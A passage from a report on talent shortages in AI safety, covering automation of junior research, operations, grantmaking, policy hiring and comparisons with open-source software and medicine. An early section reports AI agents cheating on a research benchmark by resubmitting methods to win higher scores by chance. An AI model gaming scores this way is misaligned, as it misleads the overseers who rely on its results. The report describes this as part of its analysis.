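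The contest favoured the agents because they could revise a method after seeing its score, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. Still, trying many variations on a method and keeping what works is a large part of an Iterator's job, and the agents did it cheaply.

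A further experiment raises doubts about how safe the more senior work is from automation. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, although the interviewees had expected skill in choosing a direction to become more valuable. However, the humans averaged only 2.5 years in AI safety, and each run with a human idea received only one written proposal and no continuing supervision. The agents in both groups had also read the same literature, much of it presumably by senior researchers.

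People had already defined the agents' problems by choosing the ten faults and the tests that measured them. The agents also needed watching, since Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The study does not show that agents could identify an unknown danger or decide how to measure it. In tests later in 2026, METR's staff found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful, which suggests that this remains difficult.

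Some alignment research has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems could produce convincing research of this kind that contains serious errors neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer might then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. This is a reason to want more people with good judgement, but it also implies that experienced researchers may miss the errors. Additional senior staff would reduce the risk only if they could find better ways to check the work.

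So far there is better evidence that AI can do some junior research than that employers have stopped hiring juniors because of it. The June advertisements can't show a trend, since they cover one day. If employers cut junior posts, they may eventually make the shortage of senior researchers worse. Kidd told Haimes that people develop research taste mainly through practice, by forming many hypotheses and seeing which hold up. Juniors lose that practice if their employers give the work to agents. Juniors who direct the agents themselves could test far more ideas and might learn faster, but they would still need someone experienced to point out when a good score was misleading.

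## Operations, grantmaking and policy work

AI safety organisations also need people to run them, decide which projects to fund and deal with governments. Employers report trouble hiring for all of this work, often despite receiving hundreds of applications. The evidence is strongest for grantmaking, because the largest funder says it regularly hires fewer people than it planned. The evidence for operations comes mostly from interviews, and much of the evidence for policy is unpublished.

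### Operations and field-building

How much operations staff need to know about AI safety depends on the job. Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026), in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, distinguish "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as managing a fellowship. An accountant can do good work without following the field, so employers can recruit from outside it. A fellowship manager has to judge which applicants and projects look promising, and employers usually want one who already knows the field.

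Field-builders need to know even more. They may decide which skills a training programme should teach, or advise a donor on which organisations to support. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even a junior field-builder needs broad knowledge of the risks, the organisations and the people involved. Zurek had organised effective altruism groups before becoming a field-builder and still found the move hard.

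Topaz and colleagues report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. They say non-research posts may attract hundreds of people, of whom no more than five meet the main requirements of commitment to the mission, substantial knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Topaz and colleagues have run training programmes for two years and spoken to about 30 senior people, but they don't name the employers or say how many posts they are describing. They were also launching a residency for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the need for it.

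A post that requires several uncommon qualities can attract hundreds of applicants but none who are suitable. Suppose 500 people apply for a post that requires three qualities, each found in one in ten applicants. If the qualities were unrelated, only one applicant in a thousand would have all three, so the employer would probably find nobody. In practice, people who care about AI safety are more likely to have studied it, so the odds are somewhat better. Applicant numbers also mean less than they used to, because AI has made applications so easy to write. One recruiter met candidates who could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs.

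Senior posts are even harder to fill. Zurek says that employers want heads of operations who are experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced outsiders. A recent graduate who ran a university AI safety group has probably never set up a payroll or managed a department, while a manager with 15 years in business has done both but may know little about AI safety. An employer that insists on experience and commitment may leave the post empty, and this can also stop it from hiring researchers because nobody has time to recruit and support them.

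### Experienced people trying to enter

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety investigated staff shortages in the field. They contacted about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from field-building and governance groups. Organisations most often hired through personal connections. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half the roles they fill each year are close to operations. But the leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring operations staff was not one of its main problems, and that it had found its latest recruit through a referral. A shortage that seriously affects a newer organisation may therefore hardly affect one with good contacts.

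Another 25 interviews followed, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had started their own projects.

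One employer received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Another said at least 20 candidates in each round usually looked ready for the next stage. A third found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

The employer with 20 promising candidates per round doesn't seem to lack applicants. Some interviewees also said that employers explicitly preferred an empty post to the wrong hire. This may be sensible for an organisation with six staff, where one bad hire can do a lot of damage, but it means that part of the apparent shortage comes from caution. However, the poor results in work trials suggest that employers are right not to rely on CVs.

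These interviews can't show how often employers turn away suitable people. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an article about the earlier interviews, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking.

Several people in the earlier interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had given a senior person with no background in the field a job dealing with outside institutions, and was delighted with the results. A reader who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. The reader thought newcomers can reduce other people's opinions to a few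 bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them.

Employers could solve much of the problem themselves by hiring experienced people and teaching them the rest, if a few weeks of training are enough. But if newcomers need months of mentoring, the work would fall on senior staff who are already short of time. The training time needed probably varies by job. Even the people who favoured hiring outsiders disagreed about research managers, who may need to follow the research closely.

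Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. Readers objected, and one pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about four million members and a chapter in every state. Tens of thousands of people do similar work in labour, health, religious and other movements. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common professional network and their job titles rarely mention field-building. This defence is weak, because an employer could search for "community organiser". These organisers would still have to learn about AI safety, but they already know how to recruit volunteers and keep local groups going.

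### Leadership posts

The job-board analysis includes 349 advertisements for leadership posts, with titles such as "head", "director" or "chief", at 142 organisations. Management was a main skill in 52.4 per cent of them, operations in 35.5 per cent and policy in 33.8 per cent. Research was a main skill in 8.6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of all advertisements on the board.

Employers therefore seem to want leaders with skills that research fellowships rarely teach. Zurek believes many current leaders of AI safety non-profits are or were researchers, partly because most routes into the field select for research. But the tags list only the most important skills, so some of the other leadership posts may require technical knowledge.

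The advertisements don't show whether employers found the leaders they wanted. Zurek has heard of a few organisations that had searched for a long time, but this is weak evidence of a shortage. A shortage of leaders would also be easy to miss. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty. The director's post is then no longer vacant, but the organisation has one fewer researcher and the new director might manage it poorly.

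### What grantmakers do

Grantmakers shape and start projects as well as deciding which applications to fund. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes the job, drawing on Hazell's two and a half years at Coefficient Giving. When a proposal arrives, a grantmaker investigates the plan and the people, and may suggest a different budget or make some of the money depend on results. In "active grantmaking", the grantmaker looks for a gap in the field, designs a project to fill it and tries to recruit a founder. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on other work, such as advising organisations and hiring colleagues.

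He estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff do this work worldwide, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. He says the smaller group together directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient alone gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. Its spending figures allow a rough estimate of the amount per person.

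| Coefficient's AI safety grants | Per person, if there are 60 grantmakers | Per person, if there are 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: $400 million | $6.7 million | $13.3 million |
| 2026 (planned): $1 billion | $16.7 million | $33.3 million |

If Hazell's count is right, the true averages should be higher, because he counts grantmakers at every funder while the table includes only Coefficient's money. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, gives a larger figure for new recruits in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). He expects each to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The $100 million figure can't be typical, because ten people directing that much would account for the whole $1 billion.

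A large sum per grantmaker does not by itself show a shortage, because a grantmaker can sometimes renew a big grant quickly. One reader of Muehlhauser's post compared about 1,400 people working in AI safety with 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to look after. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the comparison should include people who would work in AI safety if someone funded them. Finding those people and helping them start something takes much longer than renewing a grant.

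### Unfilled grantmaking posts

Muehlhauser says that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned in its hiring rounds, and that the money a missing grantmaker would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. Hazell saw promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient also closed an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking. This is better evidence of a shortage than most complaints about hiring in AI safety, because Coefficient clearly has the money and says that it leaves posts empty.

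Coefficient's standards are also very high. In May 2026 it extended an application deadline, saying that too few people had applied. A rejected candidate later posted an email saying that the round had attracted more than 1,500 applications. When readers asked why Coefficient didn't hire the runners-up, Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but not if they fall below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Critics suggested hiring more managers, or accepting slightly weaker candidates rather than leaving the money unspent.

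The critics have a point, but a weak grantmaker who funds bad projects can do more harm than an empty post. Hazell notes that a manager can check a researcher's work before anyone relies on it, but a busy manager will find a grantmaker's judgement harder to review. He also thinks Coefficient has probably hired too slowly in the past.

The writer Scott Alexander raised a different objection. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million, and he could not see why Coefficient needed many more permanent staff to fund such groups. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to them. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other donors, some would not use extra money well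 enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others are waiting for staff to review them. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the last year, though perhaps with less money than Alexander had in mind.

Muehlhauser expects that most of the new staff time on his team will go to planning strategy and creating new organisations. Coefficient's need for these staff therefore depends on how well active grantmaking works. 80,000 Hours gives some encouraging examples. Hazell persuaded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to start a fellowship that it had already been considering. Another grantmaker helped two researchers leave a major lab and start an organisation, and thinks they would probably have taken other jobs if the decision had been slower. However, grantmakers chose which successes to describe, and 80,000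 Hours does not count the projects that failed or never found a founder. It also discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and the author's former employer.

The need for grantmakers will probably grow. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies have gone public. Even 1 per cent of the lower figure would be $370 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Funders can expand quickly, though perhaps with some loss of quality. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, according to Zurek.

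### Whether junior grantmakers suit the job

Hazell joined Coefficient after graduate school and calls it his first real AI safety job. Muehlhauser says that general grantmaking roles often suit people straight from university, and names four early recruits (including Hazell) who directed a lot of money and helped set strategy within 18 months. Specialist roles, for example in information security or on China, require experience.

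80,000 Hours advises that even entry-level posts are hard to get without both knowledge of AI safety and professional experience. Hazell had also told Alexander that people with six or more years of work experience who could manage others were much scarcer than bright graduates. Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers had to be senior. Hazell later explained that they didn't, and Muehlhauser agreed that Coefficient can take on only so many juniors before it needs more managers. The two men's views are compatible because a graduate may do the job well, but a funder can hire only as many graduates as its experienced staff can manage.

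A critic who had built up an advocacy group with donors' money thinks that funders also lack experience making grants outside effective altruism. The critic looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five large funders, including Coefficient under its old name, and found nobody with that experience. The critic had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Applicants there knew in advance how judges would score them. For example, they could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised. The critic complains that AI safety funders judge most governance proposals without written criteria, which makes it easier for personal taste to influence their decisions.

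In a conversation with Zurek, a grantmaker who works on AI governance defended junior hires. The grantmaker argued that moving a senior person into grantmaking takes them away from other important work, that experienced people from outside the field don't always turn out well, and that a committed young person can learn. The grantmaker also thought that political advocacy teaches less than one might expect, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions reduced the risks from AI and often disagree with each other. The grantmaker had also started young, so both had a personal interest in the argument.

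The critic and the grantmaker both believe that governance work provides little feedback. The critic concludes that grantmakers can't learn much by trial and error and should copy methods that have worked elsewhere, while the grantmaker concludes that experience is less valuable. But if feedback is so poor, Muehlhauser's four successful recruits are weak evidence too. They directed a lot of money, which shows that they could do the work quickly but not that their grants achieved much. Written criteria might improve decisions however valuable experience is, and funders could introduce them without hiring anyone more senior.

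### Policy work

Policy employers often have to recruit from a narrow pool. People who work on American policy usually have to live in Washington or spend long periods there, and those who work on EU policy probably have to live in Brussels. A surplus of qualified people in Washington may therefore not help employers in Brussels much. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance, and others require a degree in law or policy.

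Many technical candidates also know little about how government works. People MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that many candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make regulations. Candidates can learn some of this by reading, but it takes experience to judge when to raise an idea and how to win over opponents. Interviewees considered placements in government offices far more useful than independent policy projects. MATS held only a few interviews about governance, so these views may not be typical.

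Unpublished evidence that Zurek saw also suggests strong demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. The fullest public account she found was from 2023, when think tanks, non-profits and labs mainly wanted researchers who could develop a useful research agenda. Employers' needs may have changed as governments began to write laws on AI. In spring 2026 Zurek could find almost no public information about hiring at policy organisations, and she was less certain about this part of the field than about any other.

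Nearly half of the job board's advertisements that listed policy as a main skill also listed research, but this could be legal or political research. The UK's AI Security Institute placed more than half of the 386 advertisements from public institutions. It listed policy skills in 39 per cent of its advertisements and software engineering in 33 per cent. The other public institutions listed policy skills in 75 per cent of theirs and software engineering in only 12 per cent.

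Policy fellowships offer weak evidence of a shortage. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. Zurek thinks they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. They may also just have been very selective, as many research fellowships are.

The supply of people with government experience may be growing. Two of the professionals interviewed in 2026, one from government and one from international policy, knew groups of colleagues who were considering a move into AI safety. Others said that upheaval in government employment had left experienced people looking for work with a purpose. These people would have to learn about AI, but they already know how officials make decisions. Some employers may undervalue that knowledge. Several people told a public health specialist, who had spent most of a 20-year career in government,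 that former officials are too rigid for AI safety. The specialist replied that public health workers constantly make decisions on new problems with too little information.

The critic of grantmaking also believes that American AI policy has too few advocates. The critic estimates that there are three researchers for every advocate, and argues that good proposals go nowhere because nobody turns them into draft laws and presses legislators to pass them. This is a shortage in the advocate's sense. The critic partly blames funders whose backgrounds are mostly in research and who may therefore prefer to fund it. If that is right, experienced political staff may be available but have no posts to apply for.

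## Open-source software and medicine: two fields with better data

In open-source software and medicine, people choose much of their own work, and researchers have measured some of the gaps that result. Open-source contributors spend very little time on security and have little desire to spend more. Doctors largely agree on which specialties are prestigious, and some of the least prestigious struggle to recruit. Funders in both fields have also tried paying people to do neglected work. Some payments got more of it done, but it is much less clear that they changed what people chose to do afterwards.

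### Security in open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, inspect and change. Contributors offer changes to a project, and its maintainers decide which ones to accept. In 2020 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports such projects, and researchers at Harvard surveyed contributors. They emailed people who worked on the most widely used projects and invited others through newsletters, social media and podcasts. Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2020) report the results in *FOSSコントリビューター 調査レポート (2020年度版)*, the Japanese edition of their "Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey". They received 1,866 responses and analysed 1,196, but only 603 people completed the whole survey. About nine in ten respondents were men, and most lived in Europe or North America.

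On average, respondents spent 2.27 per cent of their open-source time responding to security issues, and wanted to spend only 0.06 percentage points more. The exact figures are doubtful. The report's own appendix gives 2.83 per cent and 0.43 points, as its Japanese translators noticed. According to *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021), a blogger could not reproduce the published figures from the survey data, and had heard nothing from the foundation three weeks after asking how it had calculated them. But the two versions differ little in practice, since someone who gives ten hours a week to open source would spend 14 to 17 minutes on security and want to add less than three.

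These figures probably understate how much attention contributors pay to security, because a programmer who carefully writes new code to keep attackers out might count that time as writing new code. Still, respondents wanted to do little more security work, even though they thought security mattered. Many apparently wanted someone else to do it. When Nagle and colleagues asked what outside help would most benefit the project in greatest need, 66 per cent chose fixes for bugs and security flaws, and 34 per cent chose free security audits.

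Some respondents said they disliked security work. One called it a chore that withers the soul, fit for lawyers and people obsessed with procedure, and added, "I am an application developer." Another found it unbearably boring. Respondents also wanted to spend less time on tasks such as maintenance and administration, and more on new code and ideas.

Training and habit may matter as well. About 86 per cent of respondents had formal training in software development, but only 40 per cent had any in writing secure software. Nearly half said that their projects did not require people accepting changes to use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Most of those who explained why said that they didn't know about the option, or had never considered it because it wasn't the default.

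Respondents gave little sign that they avoided security because it lacked prestige. Only 38 of the 534 who ranked their motives put recognition from peers in the top three, while 216 put it in the bottom three. But people may not like to admit that they want recognition, and the question was about contributing in general, not security.

### What payment changed

Being paid ranked even lower as a motive, with 326 respondents putting it in their bottom three. It also ranked near the bottom among people who were paid for their work. Nagle and colleagues therefore doubted that paying contributors to work on security would change much, except perhaps at small projects without enough people. But three-quarters of respondents had full-time jobs, and 52 per cent earned something from open source (Linux Foundation, 2020). People who already have a salary have less reason to rank money highly, so the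 survey is a poor guide to what an unpaid maintainer would do if offered a salary.

A later survey by Tidelift (2024), whose platform companies use to pay maintainers, found that paid maintainers were 55 per cent more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior* reports smaller gaps for two of these practices. Automatic code analysis tools were used by 75 per cent of paid maintainers and 59 per cent of unpaid ones, and two-factor authentication by 76 per cent and 68 per cent. Tidelift benefits if companies believe that payment improves security, but payment may not explain the whole difference, because companies may prefer to pay for projects that are already well run.

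Tidelift also found that maintainers were spending about three times as much time on security as in its 2021 survey, so the 2020 figures may be out of date, at least for maintainers.

Better evidence comes from studies that follow the same developers or projects over time. In 2019, GitHub, the main website for open-source projects, introduced a way to sponsor developers. Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied about 100,000 users in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*. Developers who signed up for sponsorship became more productive after the launch. But those who received money then started fewer new projects and did less for the community, regardless of the amount. Their coding effort did not fall in the same way. Conti and colleagues suggest that the payments displaced some of the developers' own interest in the work, although the scheme's overall effect on new projects seemed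 positive.

Most sponsorship is small. In *Who, What, Why and How* (2021), a study of the same scheme, half the maintainers said sponsorship motivated them a great deal or fully, but only 21 per cent were satisfied with the amount. Sponsorship slightly increased development work in the short term and had no significant effect on discussion.

Larger, more targeted payments have had clearer effects. The Sovereign Tech Fund, run by a German public agency, pays for specific maintenance work on important projects. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, used unfunded projects to estimate how the funded ones would have developed without the money. Funding increased the number of changes proposed and made, and the number of new issues reported. It had no significant effect on the number of issues closed, new versions released or contributors. The money seems to have paid for more work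 without attracting more people. Domenech Burin works for the agency, but the results are not especially flattering to it.

General donations have a weaker record. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) notes that recipients use them for many purposes and that the donations don't consistently increase development. It is reasonable to expect paying for a specified task to work better, but the programmes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

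AI is adding to maintainers' work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that companies can now find software flaws cheaply, but maintainers still have to check each report, decide how urgent it is, and repair the code, often at night or at weekends. It recommends that companies send tested repairs instead of raw reports, and judge their efforts by how many repairs a project accepts per hour of maintainers' time. Anthropic's reviewers fell behind similarly, but a company can move paid engineers to the work.

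### Prestige in medicine

Doctor shortages seem to be most common in primary care, psychiatry and geriatrics, according to *Sociological analysis of the medical field*. It also cites a 2007 review by Norredam and Album, which found that doctors and medical students ranked specialties in a consistent order of prestige, with surgery at the top and psychiatry at the bottom.

*Swedish doctors choice of medical speciality and associations with cultural capital* reports how about 270 doctors rated the specialties. The share who gave each one high status was:

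| Specialty | Doctors who gave it high status |
|---|---|
| Surgery | 69% |
| Neurological specialties | 51% |
| Primary care | 15% |
| Psychiatry | 7% |
| Geriatrics | 6% |
| Laboratory specialties | 6% |

Doctors tended to favour their own specialty, but not enough to change the order. Among primary care doctors, 25 per cent rated primary care as high status, while 67 per cent rated surgery that way. Most of them had therefore gone into a specialty they did not consider prestigious. They may have failed to get into surgery or cared more about something else.

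*Prevention in practice* cites sociological research which found that doctors value specialised, high-technology work on organs in the upper body and on patients who aren't old, and that they rank diseases on similar lines. It also describes clinicians who neglected preventive care and said that it took too long, did not work or might offend patients. Many kept saying so even after finding that brief advice could be quick, effective and welcome. Researchers who watched them at work found that the real obstacle was what the doctors valued and saw as their role.

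This is a reason to be careful with the open-source survey too. A programmer who calls security boring may avoid it for that reason, or may avoid it because they don't see it as a programmer's job. The respondent who preferred to leave it to lawyers gave both explanations.

Medical students learn early which specialties have low status. In *BASH*, a survey of 960 British medical students, psychiatry and general practice attracted the most negative comments of eight specialties. The survey's response rate is unknown, and students who had heard such remarks may have been more likely to reply. *Medical students’ perceptions and attitudes about family practice* reviews interview research and finds five studies in which students saw family medicine as low in status. One of the five also reported that low status did not always affect students' choice of career.

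Students weigh a specialty's prestige against its pay, how competitive it is and how long it takes. In the interviews for *Breaking stereotypes or making compromises*, one student said that dermatology might pay more than surgery or cardiology but did not feel as prestigious. Another wanted to be a neurologist but was considering something easier, because neurology was competitive and took many years. Students without financial support or mentors felt this conflict most strongly.

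Surveys and interviews of this kind can't establish how much prestige matters compared with pay, working hours or the number of training places, because these factors often go together. If a specialty is badly paid, exhausting and looked down on, students have three reasons to avoid it and may not know which one decided the matter. The same preferences can also produce a shortage or no shortage, depending on how many training places there are and what people do when they miss their first choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 graduates want to be surgeons, 100 want to be psychiatrists, and each specialty has 200 places. If the 100 graduates who can't get a surgery place all accept psychiatry, every place is filled even though psychiatry is less popular. If half of them refuse, psychiatry has 50 empty places.

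One way to separate the causes is to change one and leave the others alone. Schemes that pay doctors to work where they are scarce come fairly close to this, because they change the money but not the prestige of the job.

### Money in return for service

These schemes give money to students or doctors who agree to work for some years in an area short of staff. The money may be a scholarship, a loan repaid through service, help with existing debts, or a direct payment. Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009), in *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas*, searched 10,495 articles for evaluations. *Interventions for supporting nurse retention in rural and remote areas* describes the 43 studies they included, 34 of which were American. Seventeen reported how many participants stayed, but only seven assessed whether the scheme made participants more likely to stay. Six assessed effects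 on the wider health system, and one assessed effects on patients' health.

A later review, *A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors*, compared 13 kinds of remedy, from peer support to recruiting abroad, and found the strongest evidence for financial incentives. Even so, only six of its 11 studies of payment for service had a comparison group. *General practice workforce retention strategies*, which summarises earlier reviews, calls the results of subsidised training for GPs mixed. The two reviews give figures for three schemes:

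| Scheme | Doctors who took the money | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: free medical school for nine years' service in the home region | 4.2 times as likely as other graduates to work in rural areas after the nine years | They may have wanted rural work from the start |
| West Virginia: payments for service | 14 of 44 (32%) stayed after their term, against 41 of 108 (38%) without payments | The groups are small, and the unpaid doctors had come by choice |
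| Canada: funding for training | About a third as likely to leave an underserved area | The figure covers only the period when they owed service |

In Japan, a student who agrees to spend nine years working in their home region probably likes the region more than most students do. Some of these students would have worked there without the scheme, so the scheme did not cause the whole difference. Selection can also make a scheme look less effective than it is, if it attracts people who badly need money and leave as soon as they can. A fair comparison would need applicants who were equally willing to sign up but did not get a place, ideally because they lost a lottery.

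The West Virginia result may not be a failure, because the doctors in the comparison group had chosen the area without extra money and so probably liked it. If the paid doctors would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the area gained 44 doctors for the length of their contracts and kept 14 of them afterwards. If most would have come anyway, it gained very little. The retention rates don't show which of these happened, and the groups are so small that the true difference in retention could easily be ten percentage points in either direction.

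The Canadian figure is evidence that contracts work while they last. A contract can fill a post for several years, which may be enough for a clinic that would otherwise have no doctor. If the doctor leaves when it ends, the clinic needs a new recruit. These schemes also mostly direct doctors to places rather than specialties. A doctor who dislikes psychiatry may be more willing to spend a few years in a small town for money than to switch to psychiatry.

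### The CyberCorps scholarship

The United States has used a similar scheme for computer security since 2000. CyberCorps pays students' tuition and a stipend, and in return they must work in government for as long as they held the scholarship. Hundreds of students meet dozens of federal agencies at a compulsory job fair in Washington each January, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Graduates have 18 months to find a qualifying post. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan, often of more than $100,000.

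Graduates have gone to the Department of Energy, other federal agencies and dozens of state and local governments. CyberScoop reports that supporters credit the scheme with helping to close the government's skills gap. The placements are weak evidence for that claim, because students who sign up may already have wanted government work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends making hiring more certain and doing more to keep graduates in government.

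Hiring became much less certain in 2025. Starting in February, NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Contract Management Agency withdrew job offers to CyberCorps students, according to nearly a dozen emails seen by the news outlet Nextgov/FCW (Defense One, 2025). Other students lost internships, which the scholarship also required. Several students told CyberScoop that they regretted joining the program.

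During a government shutdown later that year, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which helps run the scheme, said it had not yet made anyone repay a grant. MeriTalk's *OPM NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* reports that OPM was reminding graduates they could also meet their obligation by working in state, local and tribal government. OPM planned to give them more time once the shutdown ended. But in 2026 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cancelled its summer internships because of funding problems in its parent department. CyberMaterial's *CISA Cancels CyberCorps Summer Internships* reports that this was the second year of disruption for some applicants.

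A Defense Department scholarship had the same problem. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators warned that a hiring freeze would send most of its graduates to private companies. The department had budgeted over $100,000 a year for each scholarship. The graduates might still do useful security work, but not for the department.

The government may have needed these graduates as much as ever, but it was no longer willing or able to hire many of them. The shortage, as economists define it, had therefore shrunk or disappeared. The students carried much of the risk, because they had committed to working for the government without a guarantee of a job.

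### Differences from AI safety

Unlike medicine, AI safety has no licensing, and nobody plans its training places. A surgeon who wants to become a psychiatrist needs years of approved training. An interpretability researcher may need new skills to work in evaluation but doesn't need anyone's permission, so moving between specialties should be easier. But a health service can limit the number of surgeons it trains, whereas any lab, university or donor can create another interpretability post, and people who miss out can keep applying or work on their own. If prestige did draw people to interpretability, little would push the surplus towards security or operations. Coefficient Giving could influence the balance through its grants, but it doesn't control hiring at the labs.

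Medical researchers have studied the link between prestige and shortages by asking doctors to rate each specialty and comparing the ratings with where shortages occurred. A similar survey of AI safety staff and fellows would be cheap. On the evidence so far, METR's fame and Anthropic's decision to put security ahead of research make it hard to treat evaluation and security as low-prestige specialties like psychiatry. Research management and operations might fit that description better, since employers report that people drawn to the field usually want to do research.

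Open-source contributors spend a tiny share of their time on security, but we can't infer from this what share of AI safety staff work on it. AI safety organisations mostly employ people for particular jobs and can reassign them, as Anthropic did with its product engineers, whereas a volunteer can refuse. People applying for fellowships or planning independent research are more like volunteers, because they choose a subject before anyone employs them. If they find security or management dull, a general appeal to the field's needs may have as little effect on them as on a programmer who already agrees that security matters.

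Payments for service would be a poor fit for some of AI safety's shortages. A scholarship mainly produces beginners, while employers most want experienced security engineers, senior researchers and heads of operations. Even a successful scheme would take years to produce people with that experience. The Sovereign Tech Fund's approach of paying for specified work may suit a security or evaluation project that existing specialists could do if someone paid for their time. But if those specialists already work full time at a lab or at METR, the project would only move the shortage to their present employer.

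The CyberCorps students' difficulties are relevant to any programme that trains people for posts that depend on one employer or funder. AI safety fellows don't usually owe anyone years of service, so they can take another job if hiring stops. But many AI safety non-profits rely heavily on Coefficient, and FTX's collapse showed how quickly a large donor can disappear. Someone who spends three years training in a specialty that only a handful of non-profits hire for takes a risk that a general software engineer does not.

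## How recruitment and self-selection produce uneven staffing

Most people who enter AI safety choose a specialty early, often get in through a fellowship that tests their research skills, and learn from whichever supervisor has room for them. Their reputation may then depend on what they publish. Each of these steps could lead too many people into research and too few into security, management or operations. But a specialty can also be short of people because demand rose suddenly, few people have the right skills, or employers are choosy or pay too little. In several cases, these explain the shortage better.

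### Choosing a specialty

Economists often use the Roy model, named after A. D. Roy, to describe how workers choose a specialty. In its simplest form, each worker picks the specialty where their skills would earn the most. In later versions, workers also count rewards other than money, such as status or enjoyment of the work, and pick the specialty with the highest total.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 100 people can each earn $200,000 a year in interpretability. Their skill in security varies, so security employers offer some of them more than others. Security has 60 posts and interpretability has 40.

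| Workers | Offer from security | Choice on pay alone | Choice if interpretability's standing is worth $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $170,000 | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 20 | $190,000 | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 20 | $210,000 | Security | Interpretability |
| 20 | $230,000 | Security | Security |
| 20 | $250,000 | Security | Security |

If the workers care only about pay, 60 choose security and employers fill every post. If they also value interpretability's prestige at $25,000 a year, an interpretability job that pays $200,000 is worth $225,000 to them. The 20 people with security offers of $210,000 then choose interpretability instead, and 20 security posts stay empty.

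To win them back, security employers would have to offer each of them just over $15,000 more. Giving the 40 security staff they already have the same rise would add $600,000, or $30,000 per recruit. Each recruit would then cost $255,000 instead of $210,000. The result would be the same if the $25,000 were the value people put on enjoying research rather than on prestige, so we can't infer from the empty posts which of the two drew people away.

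This explanation leaves 60 people competing for 40 interpretability posts. Someone who misses out and waits a year without work loses $210,000 for a job they value at only $15,000 a year more than a security job. Making up that loss would take 14 years, so they should take the security job. Choice can explain lasting vacancies only if people prefer research much more strongly than this, overestimate their chances, or lose little money by waiting. For example, someone who spent the year in a software job paying $200,000 would lose only $10,000.

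People can easily overestimate their chances in science. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, cites the economist Paula Stephan's point that would-be scientists often lack reliable information about how recent graduates fared, and may choose careers out of love for their subject while knowing little about their prospects. AI safety fellows have a similar problem, because few programmes publish what happened to their graduates.

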